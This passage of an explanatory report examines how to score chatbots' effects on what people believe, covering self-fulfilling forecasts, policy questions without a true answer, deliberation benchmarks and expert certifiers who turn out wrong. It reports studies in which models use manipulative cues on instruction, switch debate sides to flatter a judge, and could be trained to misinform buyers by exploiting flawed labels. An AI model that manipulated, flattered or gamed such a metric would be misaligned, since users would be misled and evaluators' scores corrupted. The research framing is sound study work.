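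If the chatbot instead tells everyone that the bank is certain to fail, the chance of failure rises to 90% and the expected error is only 0.10. Saying that the bank is certain to survive also gives an expected error of 0.10. The honest forecast has the worst expected score in this example because it leaves the outcome least predictable. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows more generally that scores that are proper for ordinary forecasts can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

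### Remedies for self-fulfilling forecasts

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in the paper's model. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast has limited influence on the outcome of a yes-or-no question, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, for example if the bank can fail, survive, or get a government rescue.

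Rewarding fixed points doesn't always protect the bank either. If depositors panic only when they expect others to panic, there may be fixed points near both 5% and 95%. Either forecast would be accurate once people had reacted, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one in which the bank survives.

Another remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, as in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). A user might give the bank a 5% chance of failing if few depositors withdraw and a 90% chance if many do. The researcher scores the forecast for whichever condition occurs. This separates beliefs about the bank's finances from beliefs about a panic, so a chatbot gets no credit for false claims about the finances just because those claims started a run. But the researcher can never test the forecast for the other condition,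 and a chatbot could still influence which condition occurs. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges for AI systems.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing a small number of users on outcomes they can't affect, such as the weather. This leaves out bank runs and shortages, where a widely used chatbot could do the most damage. To measure that damage, researchers would have to give the chatbot to the customers of some randomly chosen banks and not others, then compare how many banks failed. Doing this with people's savings would be unethical, but researchers could run a laboratory version with small stakes, in which each group of depositors has its own bank.

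## What can be scored where no truth is agreed?

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer that a certifier could verify. For example, two people who know the same facts can disagree about whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Researchers can still score the factual beliefs behind each person's position. For the rest, they have proposed standards that don't require a true answer.

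### Five kinds of question

A single topic can raise several kinds of question. The examples in the table are about a proposal to raise the US federal minimum wage to $17 an hour.

| Kind of question | Example | Standard for scoring a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | What was the federal minimum wage in January 2024? | The official figure, $7.25 |
| Disputed fact | Have past increases cost many jobs? | A probability that reflects the evidence |
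| Forecast | Will Congress raise the minimum wage by the end of 2028? | The outcome |
| Policy choice | Should Congress raise it to $17? | None for the whole question, but some for its factual parts |
| Value | How much does one worker's raise matter compared with another's lost job? | None |

The second question is disputed because the studies conflict. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that advises Congress, reviewed them for its online tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*. The CBO describes many studies that found little or no effect on employment and many others that found substantial losses.

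The wording of a question doesn't always show whether it has a factual answer. "Is the minimum wage too low?" could mean "Is it too low to cover rent in most cities?", which has one, or "Should it be higher?", which doesn't. A researcher has to find out which one the user meant before scoring anything.

### Why a policy opinion has no ground truth

CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) estimated what would happen if Congress raised the minimum wage in steps to $17 by July 2029. On average, it projected that 0.7 million more people would be jobless and 0.4 million fewer would be in poverty.

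Two people can accept every number in CBO's report and still disagree about the bill. If its effects on jobs and poverty were all that mattered, a supporter would have to think that lifting one person out of poverty is worth at least 1.75 lost jobs (0.7/0.4), and an opponent would have to think it is worth less.

Suppose a chatbot raises a user's support for "Congress should pass the bill" from 40 to 60. Its accuracy gain is +20 points if the researcher sets y = 1 for that statement and −20 if the researcher sets y = 0. No fact about wages can show which label is right, so the researcher's own view of the trade-off determines the score.

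Politicians drew opposite conclusions about a higher minimum wage from the same report. In a statement published by the Committee on Education and the Workforce Democrats (2023), Representative Bobby Scott said that the benefits for workers "far outweigh the potential costs". In one published by the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, Senator Bill Cassidy said that a higher minimum wage means little to a worker who loses their job because of it.

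They also chose different numbers. Scott said up to 19 million workers would get a raise. That figure appears to combine the 8.9 million who would otherwise earn less than $17 with the 9.7 million who would earn slightly more. But CBO expected some of the first group to lose their jobs and only some of the second to get a raise. Cassidy warned of up to 1.4 million lost jobs, twice CBO's average estimate. A fact-checker could explain how each figure relates to the report, but not whether Scott or Cassidy was right about the bill.

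### Splitting one policy question into parts

A researcher can ask users about the facts separately from their support for the bill.

| Part of the question | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|
| When would the minimum wage reach $17? | Score against the text of the bill |
| What was CBO's average estimate of the increase in joblessness? | Score against CBO's report |
| How likely is it that the bill would cost more than half a million jobs? | Score against a probability, and report how the result changes across plausible estimates |
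| How likely is it that the bill would reduce poverty? | The same |
| Are the gains worth the losses? | Report how far opinions moved, without scoring them |

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. A user can know what CBO estimated and still have good reasons to think that CBO was wrong. If the bill never becomes law, no event will settle the third question. Even if it passes, economists will still have to estimate how many jobs would have existed without it.

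The questions also have to be exact. "What did CBO estimate?" is too vague to score, because an average estimate and a median estimate can differ. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported that CBO's average estimate was 700,000 lost jobs but its median was 500,000. The average is higher because CBO saw a significant possibility of very large losses. If a chatbot moves someone's estimate from 500,000 to 700,000, their answer becomes more accurate if scored against the average but less accurate if scored against the median.

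Suppose a user thinks CBO's average estimate was 3 million lost jobs. After talking to a chatbot, they think it was 0.8 million, and their support for the bill rises from 30 to 55. The actual estimate was 0.7 million, so their error fell from 2.3 million jobs to 0.1 million, an accuracy gain of 2.2 million. The researcher reports the 25-point rise in support next to that gain but doesn't call the rise an improvement.

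If a second user's support also rises by 25 points while none of their factual beliefs change, something else persuaded them, perhaps a good moral argument or flattery. Researchers can't tell which from the score, but they can use it to decide which conversations to read.

Splitting a question doesn't entirely remove the researcher's values, because someone has to choose the parts. If the researcher asks only about lost jobs, a chatbot can get a perfect score while leaving users with false beliefs about poverty. One safeguard is to ask supporters and opponents of the bill which facts they rely on, and to test users on the facts both sides name.

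### Whether a value judgement is the user's own

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use a different standard for each part of a decision. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an AI convinces this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species, their factual belief is inaccurate. If it pressures them into putting economic needs above nature, or the reverse, their value judgement is no longer authentic, meaning it doesn't reflect what matters to them. If it drafts a public comment that doesn't express their position, their action doesn't match their values.

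This avoids having to decide which values are correct. But a transcript rarely shows what someone's values were before the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, such as users regularly asking the AI to judge right and wrong for them. They used a language model to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for such patterns. They found severe potential to distort beliefs about reality in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential to distort value judgements in fewer.

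Researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, but no signs that anyone had adopted values that weren't their own. The lack of such signs is weak evidence of safety, because people who later regret a judgement may never go back and tell the chatbot, and people who don't notice the influence have nothing to report.

### Comparing AI with public deliberation

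DeliberationBench compares the influence of AI with that of deliberative polling, a process many people consider fair, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, studies balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the survey again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one that brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in 2019. Participants got 46% of factual questions right before the event and 60% after, according to *America in One Room*, the organisers' summary. A control group improved by one point.

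Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics such as taxes, climate policy, voting and the design of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 or Llama 4 Scout). Three quarters discussed one of the topics, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. For each proposal, they compared the average change in support after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

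Proposals that gained support when people deliberated also tended to do better in the AI conversations, both for US policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbot design (p = 0.01). These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how strong the association is. People who talked about travel showed no clear association, which supports the idea that discussing the topic caused the match. However, the travel group was only about a third as large, so an association would be harder to detect.

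The six models had very similar effects on opinion, though participants rated them differently. For example, participants found DeepSeek's model accurate and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most qualities.

The standard deviation of opinions, a measure of how spread out they are, rose by about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale after the AI conversations but had fallen by 0.13 in deliberative polls. The rise is uncertain, because the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than other people do, but they didn't test this.

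Comparing averages can hide such a difference. Suppose half of a group supports a proposal at 7 out of 10 and the other half at 3. Deliberation moves them to 6.5 and 4.5, while a chatbot moves them to 9 and 2. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, so by this measure the chatbot matches the poll exactly. But deliberation narrowed the gap between the two halves from 4 points to 2, while the chatbot widened it to 7.

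### Is DeliberationBench neutral about direction?

Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural. In their view, people need to agree only on whether deliberation is a legitimate way to change opinions, not on which way an AI should move them.

This is true of how the standard was made but not of how it is used, because by then the polls have recorded which way support for each proposal moved. In the 2019 poll, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 43% to 13%, and support for extending a tax credit to more middle-class workers rose from 73% to 81%. The benchmark includes both proposals, so a chatbot that increased support for the bonds would count as diverging from deliberation, even if it had used only accurate facts and fair arguments.

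*America in One Room* reports that the most polarizing proposals from both left and right generally lost support, while several centrist ones gained it. This pattern is some evidence against a bias towards either party. But a preference for the centre is still a political preference, and someone who thinks the country needs radical change has no reason to accept it as neutral.

Hewitt and colleagues concede much of this. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely free of bias. The idea that deliberation is a good way to form opinions comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are from the United States. Results also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They add that an AI could sometimes have a better influence than a poll, in which case it would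 be wrong to penalise the AI for the difference.

Kroner Dale and colleagues raise two further problems in their Cosmos Institute essay. The benchmark assumes that people in a different random sample would have changed their minds in roughly the same way. And a model could move people in the same direction as a poll by giving faulty arguments or only one side. They therefore say that developers shouldn't train models to match the polls, and that a zero or negative correlation is a warning.

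The benchmark is best used as a warning sign. If a model moved opinions against the polls on most topics, its developer would have a good reason to look at the conversations. A good match with the polls is weaker evidence, and the team recommends combining the benchmark with tests of whether models affect people's belief in true information.

### Counting manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked instead how the AI tries to persuade. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read slanted information cards.

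The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, whether or not it works. They measured it by having a language model check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's responses when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal.

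Outcome harm comes from a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. The researchers measured changes in belief and offered participants the chance to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus, among other actions. But they had no ground truth for the policy opinions or the product choices. They had invented the investment funds and food supplements, partly because talking people into real losses would be unethical, so nobody can say which choice would have been better. A participant the AI persuaded to choose a safer fund counts the same as one it persuaded to take a bigger risk.

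Accuracy can still be scored when the products are invented. The researchers wrote the descriptions, so they know which sleep supplement is described as more likely to cause morning grogginess. They could ask participants about this before and after the conversation and calculate the gain in accuracy without having to decide which supplement is better.

The frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict success. In public policy, both versions of the AI changed beliefs more than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other, although one used manipulative cues more than three times as often. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing opposing ones. In health, it reversed more views than the other version.

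Individual cues also had mixed results, with appeals to fear or guilt associated with less belief change and disparagement of other groups associated with more. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used more guilt and fear on people who were already resisting. Counting cues therefore helps show how an AI treats people, but it can't replace measuring what they end up believing. Measuring beliefs can't replace counting cues either, because an AI can bypass someone's judgement by frightening or shaming them into an accurate belief.

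### Whether the AI argues for what it believes

Another standard is whether the AI is honest, meaning that it argues for what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose a chatbot has learned from bad data that antibiotics cure colds. If it tells a user so, it is honest, but accuracy gain is negative because the user ends up with a false belief. If its operator orders it to say that antibiotics don't cure colds, the user ends up with a true belief and accuracy gain is positive, even though the chatbot is being dishonest.

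Honesty can also be scored on questions of value, because the scorer needs to know only what the AI believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested honesty in debates where two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Supporters of debate as a way to supervise AI assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Earlier experiments counted a debater as lying if it defended the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues object that a lie also requires the speaker to believe the claim is false.

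They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each of four models every question five times and treated the model's most common answer as its belief. They then discarded every question on which any model changed its answer when the question was reworded, which left 145.

The models then chose which side to argue. They often switched to the judge's side when the prompt described a judge who would probably disagree with their belief, but rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. A check for honesty can detect this kind of flattery on a moral question, but an accuracy score can't, because neither side is certified as true.

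All four models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs. The judge was another language model, and it picked the same side of a given question about 78% to 86% of the time, whoever was arguing. If that side tended to match the debaters' beliefs, they would win more often when arguing for those beliefs, even if their arguments were no better. Honest arguments might also be more convincing, but the judge's preference is a simpler explanation. When another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant.

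Carro and colleagues acknowledge that using an AI judge is a limitation and that their measure of belief is relatively weak. A model can give the same answer every time because its developer trained it to, whether or not it believes the answer in any deeper sense. The study therefore gives little evidence about how honest arguments affect people, but its method is a practical way to check whether a model changes its position to please someone.

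An honesty score also needs exceptions. A user who asks for the best case against a higher minimum wage isn't deceived by getting it, whatever the AI believes. An honest AI can still have too much influence. If a chatbot sincerely argues for its own moral views with millions of people, it may replace their judgements with its own, which Sharma and colleagues warn against. It would be better for a chatbot to give its view honestly when asked, and otherwise help people work out their own.

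### Reporting what the score leaves out

An accuracy score covers only the questions that researchers could score. It would leave out, for example, all 707 political issues in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A developer should therefore report what share of conversations the score covers, which kinds of question it omits and why.

Suppose researchers study 1,000 conversations with a chatbot. They can score only 400 of them, because the other 600 are about policy and values. In the 400, accuracy rises by an average of 8 points. Reporting that "the chatbot makes people 8 points more accurate" would be misleading, because the figure describes only 40% of the conversations. Counting the other 600 as zero would also be wrong, since it would lower the average to 3.2 points and treat every change of opinion as no change.

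A better report would give the 8 points with the 40% coverage and describe the other 600 conversations separately. It could include how far opinions moved in them, whether they mostly moved in one direction, how often the AI used manipulative cues, and how it did on any factual parts. If opinions moved by 15 points on average in the unscored conversations and only 10 in the scored ones, the accuracy score would miss most of the chatbot's influence.

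Reporting coverage also makes it harder to improve a score by dropping difficult questions. Suppose 100 of the 400 scored conversations were about disputed facts, with an average gain of −4 points. If the developer reclassified those as matters of opinion, the average for the remaining 300 would rise from 8 points to 12, although the chatbot hadn't changed. Researchers should therefore classify the questions before they see any results, and publish the list so others can check it.

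## What does the metric reward when the certified answer is wrong?

When a certifier gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the accuracy gain has the right size but the wrong sign. If these mistakes are random and equally common for true and false claims, every chatbot's score shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. But if they fall on questions that a good chatbot gets right, a worse chatbot can score higher.

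### Random mistakes

Suppose a person's belief is a distance |y − p| from the true answer y. If the certifier gives the opposite answer, the measured distance is 1 − |y − p|, so the measured gain is

(1 − |y − p0|) − (1 − |y − p1|) = −(|y − p0| − |y − p1|)

This is the true gain with a minus sign. Now suppose the certifier is wrong with probability e, whichever way people's beliefs move. If G is the true average gain, the average measured gain is

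(1 − e) · G + e · (−G) = (1 − 2e) · G

If 10% of the certified answers are wrong (e = 0.1), a chatbot that moves people 10 points toward the truth scores 8 on average, and one that moves them 5 points scores 4. Dividing by 0.8 recovers the true averages. If e is 0.5, every chatbot scores zero on average, and above 0.5 the ranking reverses.

Machine learning researchers have the same problem when they train a model on carelessly labelled examples. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues correct for this with the formula used in surrogate scoring, which recovers the true average even when true and false claims have different error rates. On an artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

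The correction also multiplies chance variation by 1.25 when e = 0.1 and by 5 when e = 0.4. It assumes that mistakes are random among the true claims and among the false ones.

Different error rates for true and false claims can change a ranking if nobody corrects for them. Suppose a certifier rejects 20% of true claims but accepts only 2% of false ones. A chatbot that teaches people true claims, with a real gain of 10 points, scores 6.0, while one that debunks false claims, with a real gain of 8 points, scores about 7.7.

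Under squared distance, random certifier mistakes also discourage justified confidence. If a claim is true and the certifier is wrong 10% of the time, a user who goes from 50% to 90% confidence gets an average measured gain of 0.16. A user who goes from 50% to 100% gets 0.15, despite ending closer to the truth. The correction fixes this problem too.

### Mistakes that a better chatbot would avoid

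Expert certifiers who trained together tend to misjudge the same questions, and a chatbot trained on a wider range of text may get some of them right. The table compares three assistants on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 50 of which the experts get wrong.

| Assistant | Right where the experts are wrong (of 50) | Wrong where the experts are right (of 950) | Answers that are true | Answers the metric counts as true |
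|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which always repeats the experts | 0 | 0 | 950 | 1,000 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 970 | 940 |
| C | 15 | 135 | 830 | 850 |

The metric is right to put C last, but it puts A ahead of B, although B gives 20 more true answers.

The correction for random mistakes doesn't fix the ranking. Suppose every user starts at 50% and moves 10 points toward the assistant's answer. The true average gain is 9.0 points for A and 9.4 for B, but the measured gains are 10.0 and 8.8. Since the experts are wrong 5% of the time, the correction divides both measured gains by 0.9, which gives 11.1 and 9.8. A still ranks above B, and its score of 11.1 is impossible because nobody moved more than 10 points.

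B disagrees with the experts on 60 questions. It is right on 40 of them and wrong on 20, so its total is 950 + 40 − 20 = 970 correct answers, compared with the experts' 950. An assistant is therefore more accurate than the certifier if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. But the metric always ranks an assistant that repeats the certifier above one that disagrees, and this ranking is correct only when the disagreeing assistant is wrong more often than right in those disagreements.

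The certifier's overall error rate doesn't show whether this condition holds. These experts are right on 95% of all questions, but on only a third of the questions where A and B disagree. The condition is also more likely to fail as chatbots improve. A test that correctly ranked C below A could later wrongly rank B below A, even with the same questions and experts.

### "Not airborne"

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that COVID-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, describe how the WHO gradually changed its position.

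Suppose that in April 2020 a chatbot told a user what aerosol scientists were saying, and the user's belief that COVID-19 spreads through the air rose from 0.40 to 0.70. The table shows the accuracy gain if the researcher uses the WHO's position at each date as the label.

| Date | The WHO's position | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne | −0.30 |
| November 2020 | Ventilation helps to control the virus | Unclear |
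| 30 April 2021 | Transmission through aerosols is important | +0.30 |
| December 2021 | Airborne transmission is important at short and long range | +0.30 |

For about 13 months, the metric would have penalised the chatbot for moving this user toward the truth. The penalty would have lasted even longer if the checker had looked for the word "airborne", because the WHO avoided that word in its April 2021 statement.

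This belief affected what people did. Someone who thinks a virus spreads by droplets and touch will clean surfaces, while someone who thinks it spreads through the air will open a window. Jimenez and colleagues argue that earlier acceptance of airborne transmission would have led to better masks and ventilation, and less money spent on disinfecting surfaces.

They trace the mistake to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin argued that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. Infection specialists accepted this for decades, and thought even tuberculosis spread by droplets until a 1962 demonstration showed it was airborne. A researcher who consulted more of these specialists in 2020 would mostly have found more people with the same training.

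Other experts did disagree. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos found in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (2021) that key committees had systematically excluded aerosol scientists, who were mostly chemists and engineers. Several of the people who wrote these two papers had argued publicly for airborne transmission, so their account of the WHO's motives deserves some caution. Greenhalgh and colleagues acknowledge that some scientists still rejected the airborne theory in 2021. But the WHO's own later statements are enough to show that its March 2020 verdict was wrong.

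### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In 1982 the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren grew a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from patients' stomachs, and soon argued that it might cause ulcers. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. Doctors now accept that the bacterium causes a large share of ulcers.

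If a chatbot in 1984 had raised someone's belief in the bacterial explanation from 0.10 to 0.50, the accuracy gain would be −0.40 measured against the medical opinion of the day and +0.40 measured against the answer doctors accept now.

The second score may not be a fair assessment of the advice, since the evidence in 1984 was thin. If a careful reader would have given the theory a 30% chance, the user started 20 points too low and ended 20 points too high, so the conversation brought them no closer to what the evidence supported. A chatbot that had made the same claim in 1975, with no evidence, would also score well today, just as a lucky forecast does.

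The corrected score also comes too late to help a developer choose between chatbots, as it does with long-range forecasts. Treatments that trials later overturn pose the same problem, because the mistaken belief is the certified one until somebody runs the trial.

### Fact-checks of the laboratory-leak theory

On the origin of COVID-19, the certifiers went from a firm answer to an uncertain one. In September 2020, PolitiFact's *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (2020) rejected the claim that the virus was created in a laboratory. On 17 May 2021, PolitiFact's editors removed the fact-check from their database and relabelled the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". They explained that their sources had included researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that more people now disputed this.

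Nine days later, Facebook announced that it would stop removing posts that called the virus man-made, citing the continuing investigations and advice from public health experts. A later addition to Rosen's (2020) *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* records the announcement.

Both organisations withdrew the certainty of the earlier verdict without concluding that the virus came from a laboratory. That alone can change the sign of a score. Suppose a chatbot raises a user's belief in a laboratory origin from 0.05 to 0.30. If the label is "false", the gain in squared distance is about −0.09. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.30, the gain is about +0.06. The sign changes at 0.175, halfway between the two beliefs. To score this user at all, a researcher would need to know whether the probability is above or below 0.175, which can't be determined from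 a verdict of "in dispute".

The certified answer must also address the exact claim the user is asking about. An engineered virus and the accidental escape of a natural virus from a laboratory are separate possibilities. In a review of a 2022 article, the fact-checking site Science Feedback rated as "unsupported" the claim that the virus was engineered and deliberately released, and said the evidence pointed to natural evolution. Even if that verdict is correct, a researcher would be wrong to use it as the label for a user who was asking about an accident.

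### An AI ahead of the accepted story

In October 2026, an AI model corrected a story that people had repeated for years about ECDSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages. ECDSA relies on elliptic curves, and the US standards agency NIST published a set of them in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve without explaining where the seed came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had picked seeds that produced curves it could break.

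According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story of the seeds' origin came from the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas, who recalled making them by scrambling a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried to find the sentence and failed. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) explains that Claude instead tested whether the seeds looked like the output of random number generators from the 1990s. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,800 times but is normal for one common generator. The seeds turned out to come from that generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

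Suppose a month earlier a chatbot had argued for this explanation, and a user's belief in the joke sentence had fallen from 0.70 to 0.20. A certifier who relied on Solinas's memory would have scored the conversation −0.50 instead of the correct +0.50. But a careful certifier would have labelled the story unverified, because it rested on one man's recollection and nobody had found the sentence.

Unlike the claim about airborne transmission, the new explanation was easy to verify. The cryptographer Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and reproduced the seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). Anyone can do the same, so nobody has to trust Claude or Anthropic.

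The experts had been right about the more important question, whether the curves were safe. Most already trusted them, and the discovery supports that view. Valsorda supposes the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 usable results. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so it would have had about a billion options, or 2³⁰, while the best-known proposal for a hidden weakness needed about 2⁷⁰. Nobody knows why the program skipped about half of the usable seeds.

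### Training on the score

A wrong label does more damage when a developer trains a chatbot on the score, because the chatbot then learns to move people toward the wrong answer. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small language model to play the seller in their house-viewing task, using belief misalignment as the training signal. Their method, reinforcement learning, makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high reward.

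| Seller | Belief misalignment (lower is better) | Task reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Model fine-tuned on filtered example conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning produced the lowest misalignment, but the seller achieved about a quarter less of its goal. Fine-tuning on filtered examples gave more than half of that drop in misalignment with almost no loss in goal achievement. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction in deception, but a percentage means little on their rescaled scores because a score of zero doesn't mean no deception.

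The labels in this experiment were correct because the researchers had invented the houses. Suppose they had instead relied on property records that list carports as garages, and that 20 houses out of 100 have a carport but no garage. The seller can see the real house. A truthful seller would leave all 100 buyers with the right belief, but only 80 of those beliefs would match the records, so it would score 80. A seller that says "garage" whenever it sees a carport would score 100 and misinform 20 buyers. Training would therefore push the seller toward the second policy, and the developer would see the score rise as more buyers were misinformed.

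If the same number of records were instead wrong because of random typing errors, the seller couldn't predict which ones, so the truth would match the record 80% of the time and a lie only 20%. Honesty would still earn the most reward, though training would need more examples. A model that saw the same houses many times might memorise the individual errors. Training with the same error rate can therefore preserve honesty or destroy it, depending on whether the model can predict the certifier's mistakes.

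Unlike training on the accuracy of statements, training on people's beliefs also teaches a model to argue persuasively for whatever the certifier accepts, because the reward grows with the size of the belief shift. A chatbot trained this way on the WHO's statements in April 2020 would have earned more reward the more firmly it convinced people that the virus was not airborne. When the WHO changed its position, a researcher could have updated the label in a minute, but the developer would have had to retrain the chatbot.

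### The case for following the consensus

Most people who reject an expert consensus are wrong. In March 2020, both aerosol scientists and people who blamed 5G phone masts rejected the WHO's account of COVID-19. Assistant C is a typical unreliable dissenter and is wrong nine times out of ten when it disagrees with the experts. Until there is good evidence that a chatbot is more like B than C, rewarding it for agreeing with the experts will leave its users better informed.

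Users can't be expected to tell when a chatbot is right to disagree with experts. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people who were unsure of a conspiracy theory roughly as far toward believing it as away from it. A chatbot free to contradict experts might persuade people of its mistakes almost as easily as its discoveries.

Following the consensus can even be the better policy for assistant B, if its wrong departures do enough harm. B has 40 right departures and 20 wrong ones, so the harm caused equals the harm prevented when a wrong departure does twice as much harm as a right one prevents. Talking a patient out of an effective cancer treatment could easily exceed that ratio. A wrong answer about the origin of a cryptographic seed does hardly any harm, so in that case B's extra accuracy should decide which policy is better.

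These are good reasons for a chatbot to defer to experts when it has nothing to add, but they don't justify describing the resulting score as accuracy, because it measures movement toward the experts' position.

The defence also depends on people continuing to check the experts. The WHO changed its position after scientists kept presenting evidence against it. If every chatbot learned to persuade people to dismiss such evidence, experts would hear fewer objections, and their mistakes might last longer.

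### Remedies and their costs

The easiest safeguard is to recheck only the questions on which two chatbots disagree. For A and B, that means 60 questions instead of 1,000. If both repeat the same expert mistake, both scores are too high, but the ranking doesn't change. However, someone has to judge the 60 questions better than the original experts did. For the elliptic curves this meant running a short program, but in April 2020 nobody could have settled the dispute about COVID-19 so quickly.

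Graded labels reduce the penalty for departing from a certifier who is wrong. For the user who went from 0.40 to 0.70 on airborne transmission, the score, measured as the reduction in squared distance from the label, is −0.33 if the label is 0 and −0.15 if it is 0.30. The second score still has the wrong sign, but it is less than half as large. But the certifier has to estimate a probability, and verdicts such as "unsupported" don't translate into one. If the certifier hedges about everything, the metric also penalises chatbots for making people rightly certain, for example that antibiotics don't cure colds.

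A "disputed" class removes doubtful questions from the average. Suppose the researcher puts 80 of the 1,000 questions in this class, including 45 of the 50 that the experts get wrong. The table shows the assumed split of B's right and wrong departures.

| | Disputed questions (80) | Remaining questions (920) |
|---|---|---|
| B's departures that are right | 36 | 4 |
| B's departures that are wrong | 4 | 16 |
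| True answers from A | 35 | 915 |
| True answers from B | 67 | 903 |

On the remaining questions, the metric now correctly ranks A above B, but it ignores the questions on which B is far more useful. Anyone who dislikes a verdict can also abuse the class by trying to make the verdict look disputed. Tobacco companies did this for decades with the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A researcher therefore needs a rule for what counts as a dispute, such as published disagreement among specialists with relevant data.

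Researchers can rescore old conversations if they store each person's two ratings with the label, its source and its date, then recalculate the gain when the certifier changes its verdict. PolitiFact made this easier by keeping the original text of its withdrawn fact-check online under a dated note, while the WHO made it harder by starting to promote ventilation without explaining why. Labels can also change back. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted airborne transmission on its website in September 2020 and took the page down three days later, according to Jimenez and colleagues, so a researcher who updated labels daily would have reversed the score twice in a week.

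Rescoring requires keeping records of what people believed, possibly for years, which raises privacy problems. It also makes older results hard to compare with newer ones unless the researcher rescores every chatbot with the same labels.

Using several certifiers helps if they are likely to make different mistakes. In 2020, a panel of aerosol scientists would have revealed the disagreement, while a second panel of infection specialists would probably have missed it. Two AI fact-checkers trained on much the same text can also repeat each other's errors. Extra panels cost money, and when panels disagree, the researcher no longer has a single score. Someone also has to decide which groups deserve a panel, since giving one to every group with a theory would make settled questions look open.

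A researcher can also give credit for how well users understand the evidence. In April 2020, she could have asked users whether the WHO said the virus was airborne, and whether any aerosol scientists disagreed. The correct answers were no and yes, and they are still correct for that date, whatever the WHO has said since. A chatbot that explained both positions would have scored well without settling the dispute.

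This approach needs a longer survey, and it measures something narrower than whether people reached the right conclusion. Someone can know what both sides say and still not know whether to open a window. A chatbot could also earn full credit by giving a fringe theory as much space as the evidence against it. To discourage this, the survey can include questions about how many specialists hold each view and how strong their evidence is, but someone has to certify those answers too.
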